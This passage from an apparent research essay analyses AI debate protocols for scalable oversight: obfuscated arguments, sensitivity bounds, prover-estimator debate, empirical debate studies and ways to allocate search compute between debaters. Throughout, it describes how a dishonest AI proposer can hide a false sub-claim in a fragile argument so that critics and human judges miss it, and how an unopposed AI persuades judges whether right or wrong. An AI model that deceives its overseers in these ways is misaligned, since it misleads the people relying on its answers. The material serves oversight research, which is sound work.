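If the main claim is false, the proposer must have answered at least one sub-claim wrongly, because the right answers would have led to the right conclusion. The sensitivity of a step, written ρ, measures how hard it is to tell such wrong answers from the right ones.

Flaws are hardest to find when a claim needs all q of its sub-claims to be true, a rule that logicians call AND. A single false sub-claim then overturns the conclusion, and a critic that picks one sub-claim at random has a 1 in q chance of finding it. AND has sensitivity q because, when all q sub-claims are true, changing any one of them to false changes the conclusion.

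A clear majority is much harder to fake. Suppose the proposer says that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption, when at most half do. It must then have falsely counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. A critic that picks a paper at random from the claimed two-thirds has a chance of at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1 in 4, of catching a lie, so the sensitivity is 4 however many papers there are.

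For any rule, a set of answers is sensitive if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ, known as fractional block sensitivity. Under AND, each answer is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sum is q. Under majority rule, if the proposer counts 66 of 99 papers as supportive, at least 17 of those answers must be reversed to change the conclusion. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, for a sum of about 3.9.

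A bare majority is nearly as fragile as AND. If the proposer claims support from 50 of 99 papers, one misrepresented paper is enough to change the result. The critic may have to check all 50, and ρ is 50.

### Choosing at random where to look

Li and colleagues turn this measure into a debate protocol. It sets a limit on ρ in advance and then proceeds as follows:

1. The proposer answers the main question.
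2. It breaks the question into q sub-questions and answers each one. If the agreed rule does not lead from these answers to the answer it is defending, it loses.
3. The critic calculates the sensitivity of this step. If it is above the limit, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-question at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-question.
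5. After d layers, a person judges the claim that is left. The proposer wins if its answer matches the person's.

If the proposer's main answer is wrong, correcting all its wrong answers to the sub-questions would reverse the conclusion, so those wrong answers form a sensitive set. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so the critic picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies one layer down. After d layers, the probability that the proposer has already lost or that the person is looking at a wrong answer is at least ρ^−d.

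The critic only needs to understand the argument's structure well enough to calculate the weights. Unlike in Irving and colleagues' original game, it never needs to know which sub-claims are false.

With 99 sub-claims per step, five layers and a limit of 4, one run has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4^5) chance of catching a lie. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,070 runs. At one minute of human judgement per run, they take 51 hours instead of 18,000 years.

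The table shows how the number of runs depends on the agreed rule and on how much support the proposer claims at each step. The first four rows assume many sub-claims.

| The proposer's case at each step | ρ | ρ^5 | Runs for a 95% chance, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, all sub-claims hold | 2 | 32 | 95 |
| Majority rule, two-thirds hold | 4 | 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| Majority rule, 60% hold | 6 | 7,776 | about 23,300 |
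| Majority rule, 55% hold | 11 | 161,051 | about 482,000 |
| Majority rule, 50 of 99 hold | 50 | 312.5 million | about 936 million |
| AND, all 99 must hold | 99 | 9.5 billion | about 28.5 billion |

An AND argument gets no saving. Because of repeats, random sampling is even slower than going through all 9.5 billion claims in order.

A dishonest proposer will likely use the most sensitive argument the limit allows, so the limit determines how many runs to budget for. Raising the limit from 4 to 6 would admit true claims with only 60% support, but every question would then need 7.6 times as many runs. Depth matters even more, because with a limit of 4 each extra layer quadruples the number of runs, and ten layers take about 3.1 million.

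If the person judging the bottom-level claims is always right, an honest proposer that knows the answers and has a sufficiently robust argument wins every run. A single loss is then enough to reject an answer, and the extra runs cause no false rejections. But if people misjudge 1% of these claims, an honest proposer will lose about 31 of 3,070 runs, and a liar might lose only about three more. Telling the two apart reliably would take over 100,000 runs, even if one knew the error rate exactly. Deep arguments therefore need very accurate judges as well as more search.

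### Why a cleverer protocol would not help

Li and colleagues prove that better rules cannot remove the need for search. Their proof also shows that their protocol is close to the best possible, as long as the only way to learn what people would judge is to ask them. The proof holds even if an honest critic and the judge are merged into a single checker that sees the whole tree, chooses each question based on earlier answers and can communicate with the proposer without limit.

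Suppose a single AND step has 99 sub-claims and the checker has time to examine 50. However it chooses them, it will examine at least one sub-claim no more than 50/99 of the time. A liar can put the one false answer there. Whenever the checker misses that sub-claim, it sees exactly what it would see if the argument were sound.

For a whole tree in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is always a sensitive set of bottom-level answers that m questions hit with probability at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the truth of those answers makes the main claim false, but it changes the checker's chance of accepting the claim by at most m/ρ^d. Suppose the checker must be right with probability at least 1 − ε both when the claim is true and when it is false. Its chance of accepting must then differ by at least 1 − 2ε between the two cases, so

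m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

For the five-layer example with ρ = 4 and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 922 questions. The protocol uses 3,070 runs, about 3.3 times that minimum. For an AND argument with 99 sub-claims per step, the minimum is about 8.6 billion questions.

The bound holds for each individual tree whose bottom-level questions are all different, which is a stronger result than showing that some hard tree exists. If the questions were all the same, one check would be enough. The bound also assumes that the tree is fixed. A proposer can reduce the number of checks by finding a more robust argument for the same claim, so extra search is useful to an honest proposer too.

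### What thinking alone can save

The bound counts only the questions put to human judgement, not any other computation. However long a critic reasons between questions, it still needs the same number of answers. Extra inference compute can bring that number below the bound only by replacing some of the answers with predictions of what the judge would say.

Language models can predict a human judge's verdicts to some extent, because they have learned a great deal about human judgement. A critic with perfect predictions could search the tree privately and show the judge a single false claim. Finding that claim might still take billions of predictions, but they would use computer time instead of human time. Imperfect predictions are riskier, because a liar gains most from false sub-claims that the critic expects the judge to accept. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read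 the code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker relaxation of their assumption would allow better protocols.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that, with extra structure, a single untrusted AI system can prove its answer to a checker without a critic. Earlier work had shown that this fails for some computations that consult human judgement. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all.

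Chen and colleagues avoid this in two cases. In the first, the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. One of their protocols then needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, or on the order of 100 if the result can withstand errors in 1% of them. This protocol is secure only against cheats with realistic computing power.

In the second case, the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a strong mathematical pattern that links each answer to the others, so a single question to their source is enough. One can convert a database into this form, but there is no reason to expect human judgement to follow this pattern. The first case is more relevant to debate and depends on the same kind of robustness as Li and colleagues' protocol.

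This kind of robustness is hard to maintain over many layers. In the tree with 99 sub-claims per step, a liar needs 17 false answers at the top, 17 beneath each of those, and so on. Five layers down, the liar needs 17^5 (about 1.4 million) false claims out of 9.5 billion. That is only about one in 6,700, even though each step can withstand errors in about a sixth of its answers.

### Proved limits and conjectured ones

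The ρ^d bound is a theorem about arguments that depend on human judgement. It does not apply to the RSA-2048 example, because whether one number divides another is a matter of arithmetic. Exposing the lie there is hard only because nobody has published a fast way to factor such numbers.

Finding a short refutation is an NP problem if a computer can quickly check the result. *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (Recht, 2026) explains that the question is whether NP contains problems outside P, the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently. If P and NP were equal, a critic could always find such a refutation, when one exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most researchers believe P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

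Several narrower beliefs of this sort have recently turned out to be false. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Any NP problem, including the search for a checkable refutation, translates into 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

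OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm found by AI. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in its running time grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which is slower than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithm can also count the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with another AI-discovered algorithm. Both results have Lean proofs. Many other problems had seemed hard only because the hypothesis implied they were, and those arguments no longer hold.

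This does not yet help a debater with an actual search. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything better than try every possibility. For the faster of its two versions, the input must have at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

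A month later, *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) described a quantum algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI, for the structured lattice problems behind some of the main encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but this algorithm too appears to be impractical.

Factoring has not been solved in the same way. Rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a polynomial-time method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of 25 November. Recht called factoring one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory and said he wouldn't be surprised if someone had broken RSA.

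In debate, an obfuscated argument built on a conjecture is therefore safe for the liar only until someone finds a better algorithm. A critic with a large research budget might find one, and every later critic could use it. But a better algorithm cannot reduce the number of human judgements that a fragile argument requires. A debate designer should therefore ask which kind of difficulty a hard argument has before deciding whether to spend more compute on search.

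### Writing the whole argument out

The honest critic's task is easier if the proposer must write out every step, as in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In its simplest form, the proposer writes an argument of T steps, the critic points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step against the earlier steps it depends on.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one written step must be wrong. The critic can go through the steps in order, compare each with its own prediction of human judgement, and stop at the first mismatch. Extra computing power does not help the liar, because no steps are left unwritten where the error could be hidden. The honest side's work grows at most in proportion to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

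This works well when the full argument is a manageable length. For a contract with 10,000 passages, the critic can check every passage, and a person only has to look at the disputed one. For the five-layer tree, the protocol would need just one human judgement, but the debaters would have to write and check 9.5 billion steps, which is nearly a trillion tokens at 100 tokens per step. Random sampling avoids that work but needs about 3,070 human judgements. Which method is better depends on the relative cost of people and computation, and on how fragile the argument is.

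The judge's share of the work can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If the disputed computation consists of s simple logical operations, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. For a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the operation that the critic disputes and three more for its two inputs and its output.

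If the debaters are all-powerful, a similar logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. But like the original debate theorem, this result assumes that the critic can find the error.

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended doubly-efficient debate to uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the proposer excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the critic disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with it.

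This version also requires robustness, meaning that if every human answer becomes slightly more or less likely to be "yes", the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most K times as much. An average over many answers meets this condition with a small K, but a conclusion that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because changing one answer reverses it.

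The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. However, the constants are so large that the published protocol, taken literally, requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step even when K is 1. The theorem therefore describes how the number of judgements grows and should not be read as an estimate of how many are needed in practice.

The need to write the argument down is a more basic limit, which restricts this version to problems in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). In this class, a prover called Merlin supplies a written proof of limited length, and a verifier called Arthur checks it with a procedure that may use random choices. If the claim is true, Arthur accepts at least one possible proof with probability above two-thirds, and if it is false, he accepts any proof with probability below one-third. When human judgements are not random, the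 corresponding class is NP.

In a debate, the proof is the proposed answer and its full justification, such as a research plan with a reason for each step. A model that has learned translation from large amounts of unpaired text in two languages may translate a sentence correctly without being able to explain why in steps a person could follow. Giving the critic more compute does not help, because the honest proposer cannot produce the argument.

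### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives probabilities and the proposer has to show where they are wrong. The debate still uses a tree of sub-claims, but most of the tree can remain unwritten. In each round, the proposer says whether the critic's current probability for a claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims. The critic then gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. The protocol draws one combination at random and applies the agreed rule to it. The proposer gains if the result differs from the critic's earlier probability in the direction the proposer predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The proposer then chooses the next sub-claim to examine. In the last round, human judgement replaces the critic's probabilities.

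An example shows why this defeats obfuscation. Suppose the proposer offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer picks one and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true and the proposer gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the proposer loses 0.9. On average these cancel, so the proposer gains nothing from an error that neither side can locate. Under the older rules, the critic would have had to name the false sub-claim and would have failed nine times out of ten.

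Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the two-part main theorem in a version dated July 2026, after three of the current co-authors found an error in an earlier preprint. The error was in the definition of stability, the condition that small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims must not change the conclusion much. The corrected definition replaces conditional probabilities with the overall probability of each sub-claim. It is equivalent to a limit on ρ, the same quantity as in Li and colleagues' protocol.

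The first part of the theorem guarantees an honest proposer an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if it can answer every sub-claim it uses and its argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ at every step. This holds however much compute the critic has.

The second part concerns the critic. For any strategy the proposer adopts, there is a critic that keeps the proposer's average payoff below

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

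where η is a margin that one can make as small as one likes. Lying therefore costs the proposer payoff on average. This holds even when the proposer's arguments are fragile or obfuscated, so stability matters only for accepting true claims and not for rejecting false ones.

The critic's overhead is of the order

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. This is the number of elementary operations that the critic needs, counting a call to the proposer's own strategy as one operation. The critic therefore needs more compute than the proposer, but by a factor that does not depend on how hard the sub-claims are. No fixed factor of this kind exists for a critic that has to find a hidden prime factor by any known method.

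In practice, the factor can still be huge. The term q · 2^(3q) is 128 for two sub-claims per step, about 164,000 for five, about 10.7 billion for ten, and more than 10^91 for 99. It grows this fast because the critic has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. Li and colleagues' protocol has no such term, and its critic can handle 99 papers by drawing one at random.

The margin η also requires a lot of compute. To ensure that the trained proposer answers more than 95% of questions correctly, the theorem requires η to be 1% of 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and five layers, 1/η² is then about 170 billion. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained critic might need far less.

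The theorem shows that a relatively small critic exists, but it doesn't provide a way to obtain it by running a longer search. The proof constructs the critic through a series of small corrections, each of which uses the true answers to the sub-claims. Working out those answers could take exponential time, so nobody can carry out the construction, and the critic has to be found through training.

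Li and colleagues' later protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate for the same kinds of problem. Prover-estimator debate makes lying unprofitable on average over many questions, and its critic must adapt to the particular proposer it faces. In the later protocol, the honest strategy is best on every question, whatever the opponent does. Both protocols still depend on ρ^d. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the difference in payoff between honest and dishonest proposers gives a useful training signal.

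### True arguments that fail the test

Both protocols reject true claims whose only available arguments are fragile. For example, a correct mathematical proof with 99 essential lemmas is an AND argument, so an honest proposer who uses it loses unless the limit on ρ is at least 99. The protocols are designed this way because they cannot distinguish such a proof from an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this is often reasonable, because one should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. They suggest using Lean proofs for mathematics and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In a code review, for example, the proposer would supply enough tests that the code probably works even if some tests are weaker evidence than they seem.

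The honest proposer needs only one stable argument, even if most of its possible arguments are fragile, so looking for independent lines of evidence is a good use of extra compute. Repeating questions to the judge is less useful. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, which protects against slips by the judge. But if a proof has 99 essential lemmas and the judge considers each one nine times, a single false lemma still accounts for only 1 in 99 of the questions.

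In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but said that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, which mentions avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

She objected that the original problem was to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. In her view, rejecting false arguments was never the hard part, because a judge can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from the 2020 post.

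Irving agreed. He said the team hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, thought the result should still change the minds of people who had believed that obfuscation lets false claims win. He thought the practical question was how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. He proposed testing this with questions about research taste, such as whether a textbook proves one theorem using another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot.

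Barnes thought stable arguments might be common. The honest debaters in her own experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would be able to locate any flaw in an argument. In the RSA example, mathematicians can quickly judge whether a proposed lemma in the proof of the primality test is right, but not which range of numbers contains a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept the long proof and still reject the list of ranges, but nobody has designed one yet.

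## Who gets the extra compute when the honest side is unknown

Extra search does the most good when only the honest debater gets it. But favouring the honest debater requires already knowing which answer is right, which is what the debate is meant to find out.

In experiments on questions with known answers, researchers can give the honest debater 100 attempts and the dishonest debater one, then measure how often the honest debater wins. This win rate is an upper bound on what the extra compute could achieve, because the compute always goes to the honest debater, and nobody can ensure that on an open question.

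Guessing who is honest recovers only part of that benefit. Suppose the honest debater wins 90% of the time when it gets the extra compute and 50% of the time when its opponent does. If the judge assigns the compute based on a first impression that is right 70% of the time, the honest debater wins 78% of debates, compared with 70% if a coin toss decides. The real figure would probably be lower than 78%, because first impressions are more likely to be wrong on questions where the honest debater is already struggling.

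Barnes and colleagues instead used their knowledge of the answers to favor the dishonest debater. Their rules didn't specify which of several disputed objections a debate should pursue, so they let the dishonest debater choose. A debate that works under that rule should also work under a fairer one. An experiment could likewise give one side extra compute for more attempts, favoring the honest side in one run and the dishonest side in another. Comparing the results would show how much it matters which side gets the extra compute.

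### Equal budgets for both sides

Giving both debaters the same compute budget doesn't require knowing the answer, but it helps only if the honest debater gains more from extra search than the dishonest one does.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters led a judge to more truthful answers on a reading task. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens. The judge could not see the story, but a tool confirmed whether each quotation from it was genuine. The team varied the debaters' strength by using different models and by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 32. A model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive argument from each batch.

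More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments on each side, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

The choice of model affected persuasiveness more than the number of samples did. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling beat its single-sample version in 77% of debates. For the stronger GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 won 53% of debates against best-of-4 and 50% against best-of-8. Best-of-32 brought no further gain, but that setting also used more random sampling, which may have hurt performance.

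When a single AI argued for an assigned answer without an opponent, more optimisation made judges less accurate, because the AI improved most at defending wrong answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people often use AI in this one-sided way, deciding whether to accept one model's answer. All the inference compute then goes to one side.

Khan and colleagues also read the debates that human judges got wrong, which were 12% of the total. In 67% of these, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. Often the debater had not used a passage in the story that clearly supported the right answer or disproved an opponent's claim. More search could have helped there. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes.

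Results on a wider range of tasks were weaker. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. On tasks where only the debaters could read a source text, the honest side's advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debaters' strength. There was no clear trend on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

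Both studies used models that are now old. Arcadia Alignment's 2026 experiment, which set the proposer's and critic's budgets separately, also found that a more selective critic barely changed the proposer's accuracy.

A simple model shows how equal budgets can help at first and then stop helping. Suppose each attempt gives the honest side a 5% chance of finding a decisive argument and the dishonest side a 2% chance of finding a false argument that looks just as decisive. A debater wins if only it has such an argument, and the judge guesses if neither does. The table shows how often the honest side wins, depending on what the judge does when both have one.

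| Attempts per side | Judge cannot tell them apart and guesses | Judge recognises the valid argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 61% | 65% |
| 30 | 67% | 84% |
| 100 | 56% | 99% |
| 300 | 50% | 100% |

If the judge cannot tell the arguments apart, the honest side's advantage peaks at about 30 attempts and then disappears, because both sides eventually find something convincing. If the judge can tell them apart, more search keeps helping the honest side. Equal budgets therefore work best when the judge has a reliable way to check arguments.

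Organisers can also spend the compute on repeating the debate, which treats both sides alike. Khan and colleagues collected several human verdicts on each question, each based on a separately generated debate. Combining the verdicts, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 88% to 95–98%. They could not say whether this mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

### Whether the truth makes evidence cheaper

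Economists have studied a similar problem in court cases, where each side pays for its own evidence and shows the court only what helps its case.

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and naively treats the evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

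In *Strategic behavior at trial*, Botelho (2001) explains the model as a coin-flipping experiment. The chance of heads represents the defendant's true liability, and every flip costs the same. The plaintiff reports only heads, and the defendant reports only tails.

Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and each side flips it 100 times and hides its unfavourable flips. The jury sees about 70 heads and 30 tails, which still gives the right answer. This works because the side that is right needs fewer flips to get each piece of favourable evidence: the plaintiff needs about 1.4 flips to get a head, and the defendant needs about 3.3 to get a tail. But if the plaintiff can make only 50 flips, the jury sees about 35 heads and 30 tails, and estimates liability at 54%.

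This result depends on how the jury's bias works. Botelho describes a later paper by Farmer and Pecorino in which a different kind of bias remains despite competition between the two sides and can get worse.

Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, studied a court that sees only each side's best piece of evidence, a setup closer to a critic presenting one refutation. In their damages model, each side keeps obtaining expert estimates until it gets one that is favourable enough. The court then awards the average of the two estimates it sees.

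Suppose the true damage is $100 and experts' estimates are spread evenly between $50 and $150. Each estimate costs the defendant $1 and the plaintiff $4. By Daughety and Reinganum's formulas, the defendant stops searching at the first estimate below $70, and the plaintiff stops at the first one above $110. The average award is $95. If the plaintiff's cost rises to $16 per estimate, the average award falls to $85. If both sides had the same cost, it would be $100.

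Equal costs can still be unfair. Suppose estimates follow an exponential distribution with an average of $100, so most are low and a few are very high. If both sides pay $40 per estimate, the average award is about $91, because the plaintiff can seldom afford to keep looking for a high one. If both pay $1, the average award is about $251.

Decisive refutations are rare, like those high estimates, so the critic seldom finds one when both sides have the same small budget. This favours the proposer. Increasing both budgets equally shifts the advantage towards the critic, even when the critic is wrong, if false objections can also convince the judge.

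Daughety and Reinganum considered taxing the side with cheaper evidence, but a court cannot see how many estimates each side obtained. People who run AI debates can count each side's attempts, but they share another problem with courts. When estimates are unevenly distributed, the right correction depends on the true damage, which the trial is supposed to determine.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, assume a stronger link between truth and evidence. In their model, as described by Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) in *Sequential Advocacy*, two agents investigate opposing causes at the same cost. Evidence exists only for a cause that has merit, and neither agent can forge it, so an agent whose cause has no merit will find nothing however long it searches.

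These models assume a link between truth and the effort needed to produce evidence, so they cannot show whether that link holds in debate. It clearly holds when a critic claims that a program crashes on a particular input, because the judge can run the program. Obfuscated arguments reverse the link, since a liar needs far less effort to make one than a critic needs to find its flaw. Khan and colleagues' reading task falls in between. Judges were most accurate when debaters could show only quotes, less accurate when debaters could add their own arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone.

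### More compute for every critic

If the main worry is accepting wrong answers, organisers could give extra compute to the critic in every debate. They don't need to know the answer to do this, but it helps the dishonest side whenever the proposer is right.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The extra compute raises the detection rate f, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, from 50% to 80%. It also raises the false rejection rate e, the share of right answers that the judge rejects, from 5% to 12%.

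| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | 100 | 160 |
| Right answers rejected (of 800) | 40 | 96 |
| Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | 860 | 864 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 88% | 95% |

The critics caught 60 more wrong answers, but the judge also rejected 56 more right ones. Four-fifths of the extra compute went to critics attacking right answers. If the organisers had known which answers were wrong, they could have caught the same 60 with a fifth of the extra compute, without the judge rejecting any additional right answers.

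The trade is more worthwhile when someone will act on the accepted answers, because it makes those answers more reliable. The extra compute is clearly useful if accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, but it barely helps if both mistakes are equally bad.

Whether the critics' extra compute helps also depends on how often the proposer is wrong. At these rates, if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the extra compute does more good than harm only when more than 19% of the proposer's answers are wrong. If 5% are wrong, then for every 1,000 answers, the critics catch 15 more wrong ones, but the judge also rejects about 67 more right ones.

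A capable proposer's error rate can easily fall below that threshold. Kenton and colleagues studied debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given by itself. That answer was wrong on 12% of questions with a source text, 16% of the other text questions and 29% of image questions. If f and e changed as in the example, extra compute for the critic would reduce the number of correct verdicts on both kinds of text question.

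Giving the extra compute to the proposer instead would usually favour the honest side, but mostly on questions where that side needs the least help. When the proposer is wrong, the extra compute makes its case more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also tested the extreme case, in which an AI argued unopposed for the answer it preferred. The judge found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

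Organisers can improve the critic's rule by reducing false rejections. A check that discards most false objections would help, as would giving the proposer enough compute to answer the rest. If the extra search raised e only from 5% to 6%, the critics would catch 60 more wrong answers and reject eight more right ones.

### More compute where there is doubt

Extra search is wasted on debates that are already clear. Organisers could start with a short debate and give both sides more search only if the judge is unsure. This works if the judge tends to be unsure when it is wrong.

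Human judges met this condition fairly well in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In debates where the judge asked no questions, judges had at least 75% confidence in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Judges were right about 88% of the time overall, so roughly two-thirds of their mistakes were among the other 35% of verdicts. Extra search on about a third of the questions could therefore cover most of the mistakes.

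The remaining third would get no further scrutiny because the judge was confident. A dishonest debater that convinces the judge early would avoid the extra search. Also running the extra search on a random sample of confident verdicts would show how often it overturns them.

AI judges were less suitable for this rule because they were consistently overconfident. When Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, in 25% of cases GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict but stayed more than 98% confident.

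Organisers could decide when to give extra compute based on disagreement between the debaters instead of the judge's confidence. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater could concede or challenge an objection, and the debate continued only on a challenged objection. Both sides could get extra compute for that narrower question. However, a dishonest debater can challenge valid objections. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may have no specific objection to raise, so the extra search would never start.

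The order of search also matters. In Beniers and colleagues' model, two agents search over two periods, and their pay depends on the final decision. If one finds evidence in the first period, the other can at best keep the status quo. It will stop searching unless that result also earns a reward, but then an agent may be paid without working. Letting the agents search in turn avoids some of this cost, because the second agent's reward can depend on what the first one found. But this takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

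A debate could use a similar sequence, in which the critic searches first and the proposer gets extra compute only if the critic finds an objection that passes a basic check. In the 1,000-answer example, most of the proposers' extra compute would go to answers that the judge might otherwise reject. The extra compute would also help some proposers defend wrong answers, so the judge would still need to be able to check their replies.

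### Letting debaters buy more search

The debaters usually know better than the organisers whether further search would help, so the organisers could let them give up part of their score in exchange for more compute.

Barnes and Christiano proposed a payment of this kind for a different purpose. In an earlier version of their rules, a random draw decided which debater chose the next sub-claim to examine. A dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it won the draw, so the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to evaluate.

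Under the new rule, both debaters state at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, it chooses the next sub-claim. If both will, a random draw decides which of them chooses. The dishonest debater therefore loses some of its score each time it stalls.

The same idea could apply to search, with points deducted for extra attempts. Suppose a win earns one point and 100 more attempts lose 0.1 points. A critic that expects to lose otherwise should make those attempts if they have more than a 10% chance of changing the result. An honest critic with a 30% chance of finding the flaw would make them, while a dishonest critic with a 5% chance of finding a convincing false objection would not. The extra compute would therefore go to the honest side without anyone having to identify it.

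But if the false objection has a 30% chance of convincing the judge, the dishonest critic will pay for extra compute too. Charging for compute gives it to debaters that expect search to win them the debate, and these are mainly honest only if the judge is hard to fool.

Letting debaters trade points for extra compute also doesn't help against obfuscated arguments. If one assertion in 1,024 is false, 100 random attempts have about a 9% chance of finding it. If the search required giving up 0.1 points, an honest critic would lose points on average by searching, even if it were certain that the proposer's conclusion was wrong. Reducing the deduction would help only until the proposer added more layers to the argument.

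A judge might also treat a debater's willingness to pay as evidence. Daughety and Reinganum describe models by other economists in which an innocent defendant proves its innocence by outspending a guilty one. This works because the models assume that claiming innocence costs an innocent defendant less than a guilty one. Without a similar cost difference between honest and dishonest debaters, the judge can learn little from high spending about who is right.

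### A separate searcher for both sides

Organisers could also use a separate model to search for evidence and give everything it finds to both debaters. Neither side could then hide an unfavourable result, and nobody would have to decide which debater deserved more compute.

A separate searcher that shares its results with both debaters can use compute more efficiently when the same search is useful to both. If it runs a program on 1,000 inputs, a failure helps the critic, and a clean run gives the proposer some evidence that the program works. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the flaw in a false claim. If the debaters split 100 attempts equally, the honest critic has a 39% chance of finding the flaw. If the searcher makes all 100 attempts and shares the results, the chance rises to 63%.

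Courts sometimes do something similar. Daughety and Reinganum note that courts often gather their own evidence in child custody disputes, and some have appointed scientific panels to assess medical evidence about breast implants. They suggest that gathering evidence this way might reduce the bias caused by unequal search costs, but they did not analyse how it would change the two sides' behaviour. Botelho models a court that can use its own expert, the parties' evidence or both, and warns that court-appointed experts can be biased too.

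The searcher also needs a reason to look for evidence on both sides. If an agent's pay depends on the final decision, finding strong evidence for both sides may earn it no more than finding nothing, because the two findings cancel out. Dewatripont and Tirole base their case for advocates on this problem. Beniers and colleagues explain that it is easier to motivate two agents that each search for one side.

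Organisers could reward an AI searcher directly for its findings when a computer can check them, as with inputs that crash a program. This is much harder when the evidence is open to interpretation. In those cases, a debater about to lose has a stronger reason to keep looking than a neutral searcher does.

Debaters who share a searcher may also both miss whatever it misses, and the judge may take the lack of findings as evidence that the answer is right. Using a different model as the searcher or letting each debater keep a small search budget of its own would reduce this risk.

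## What larger search budgets do to the incentives in training

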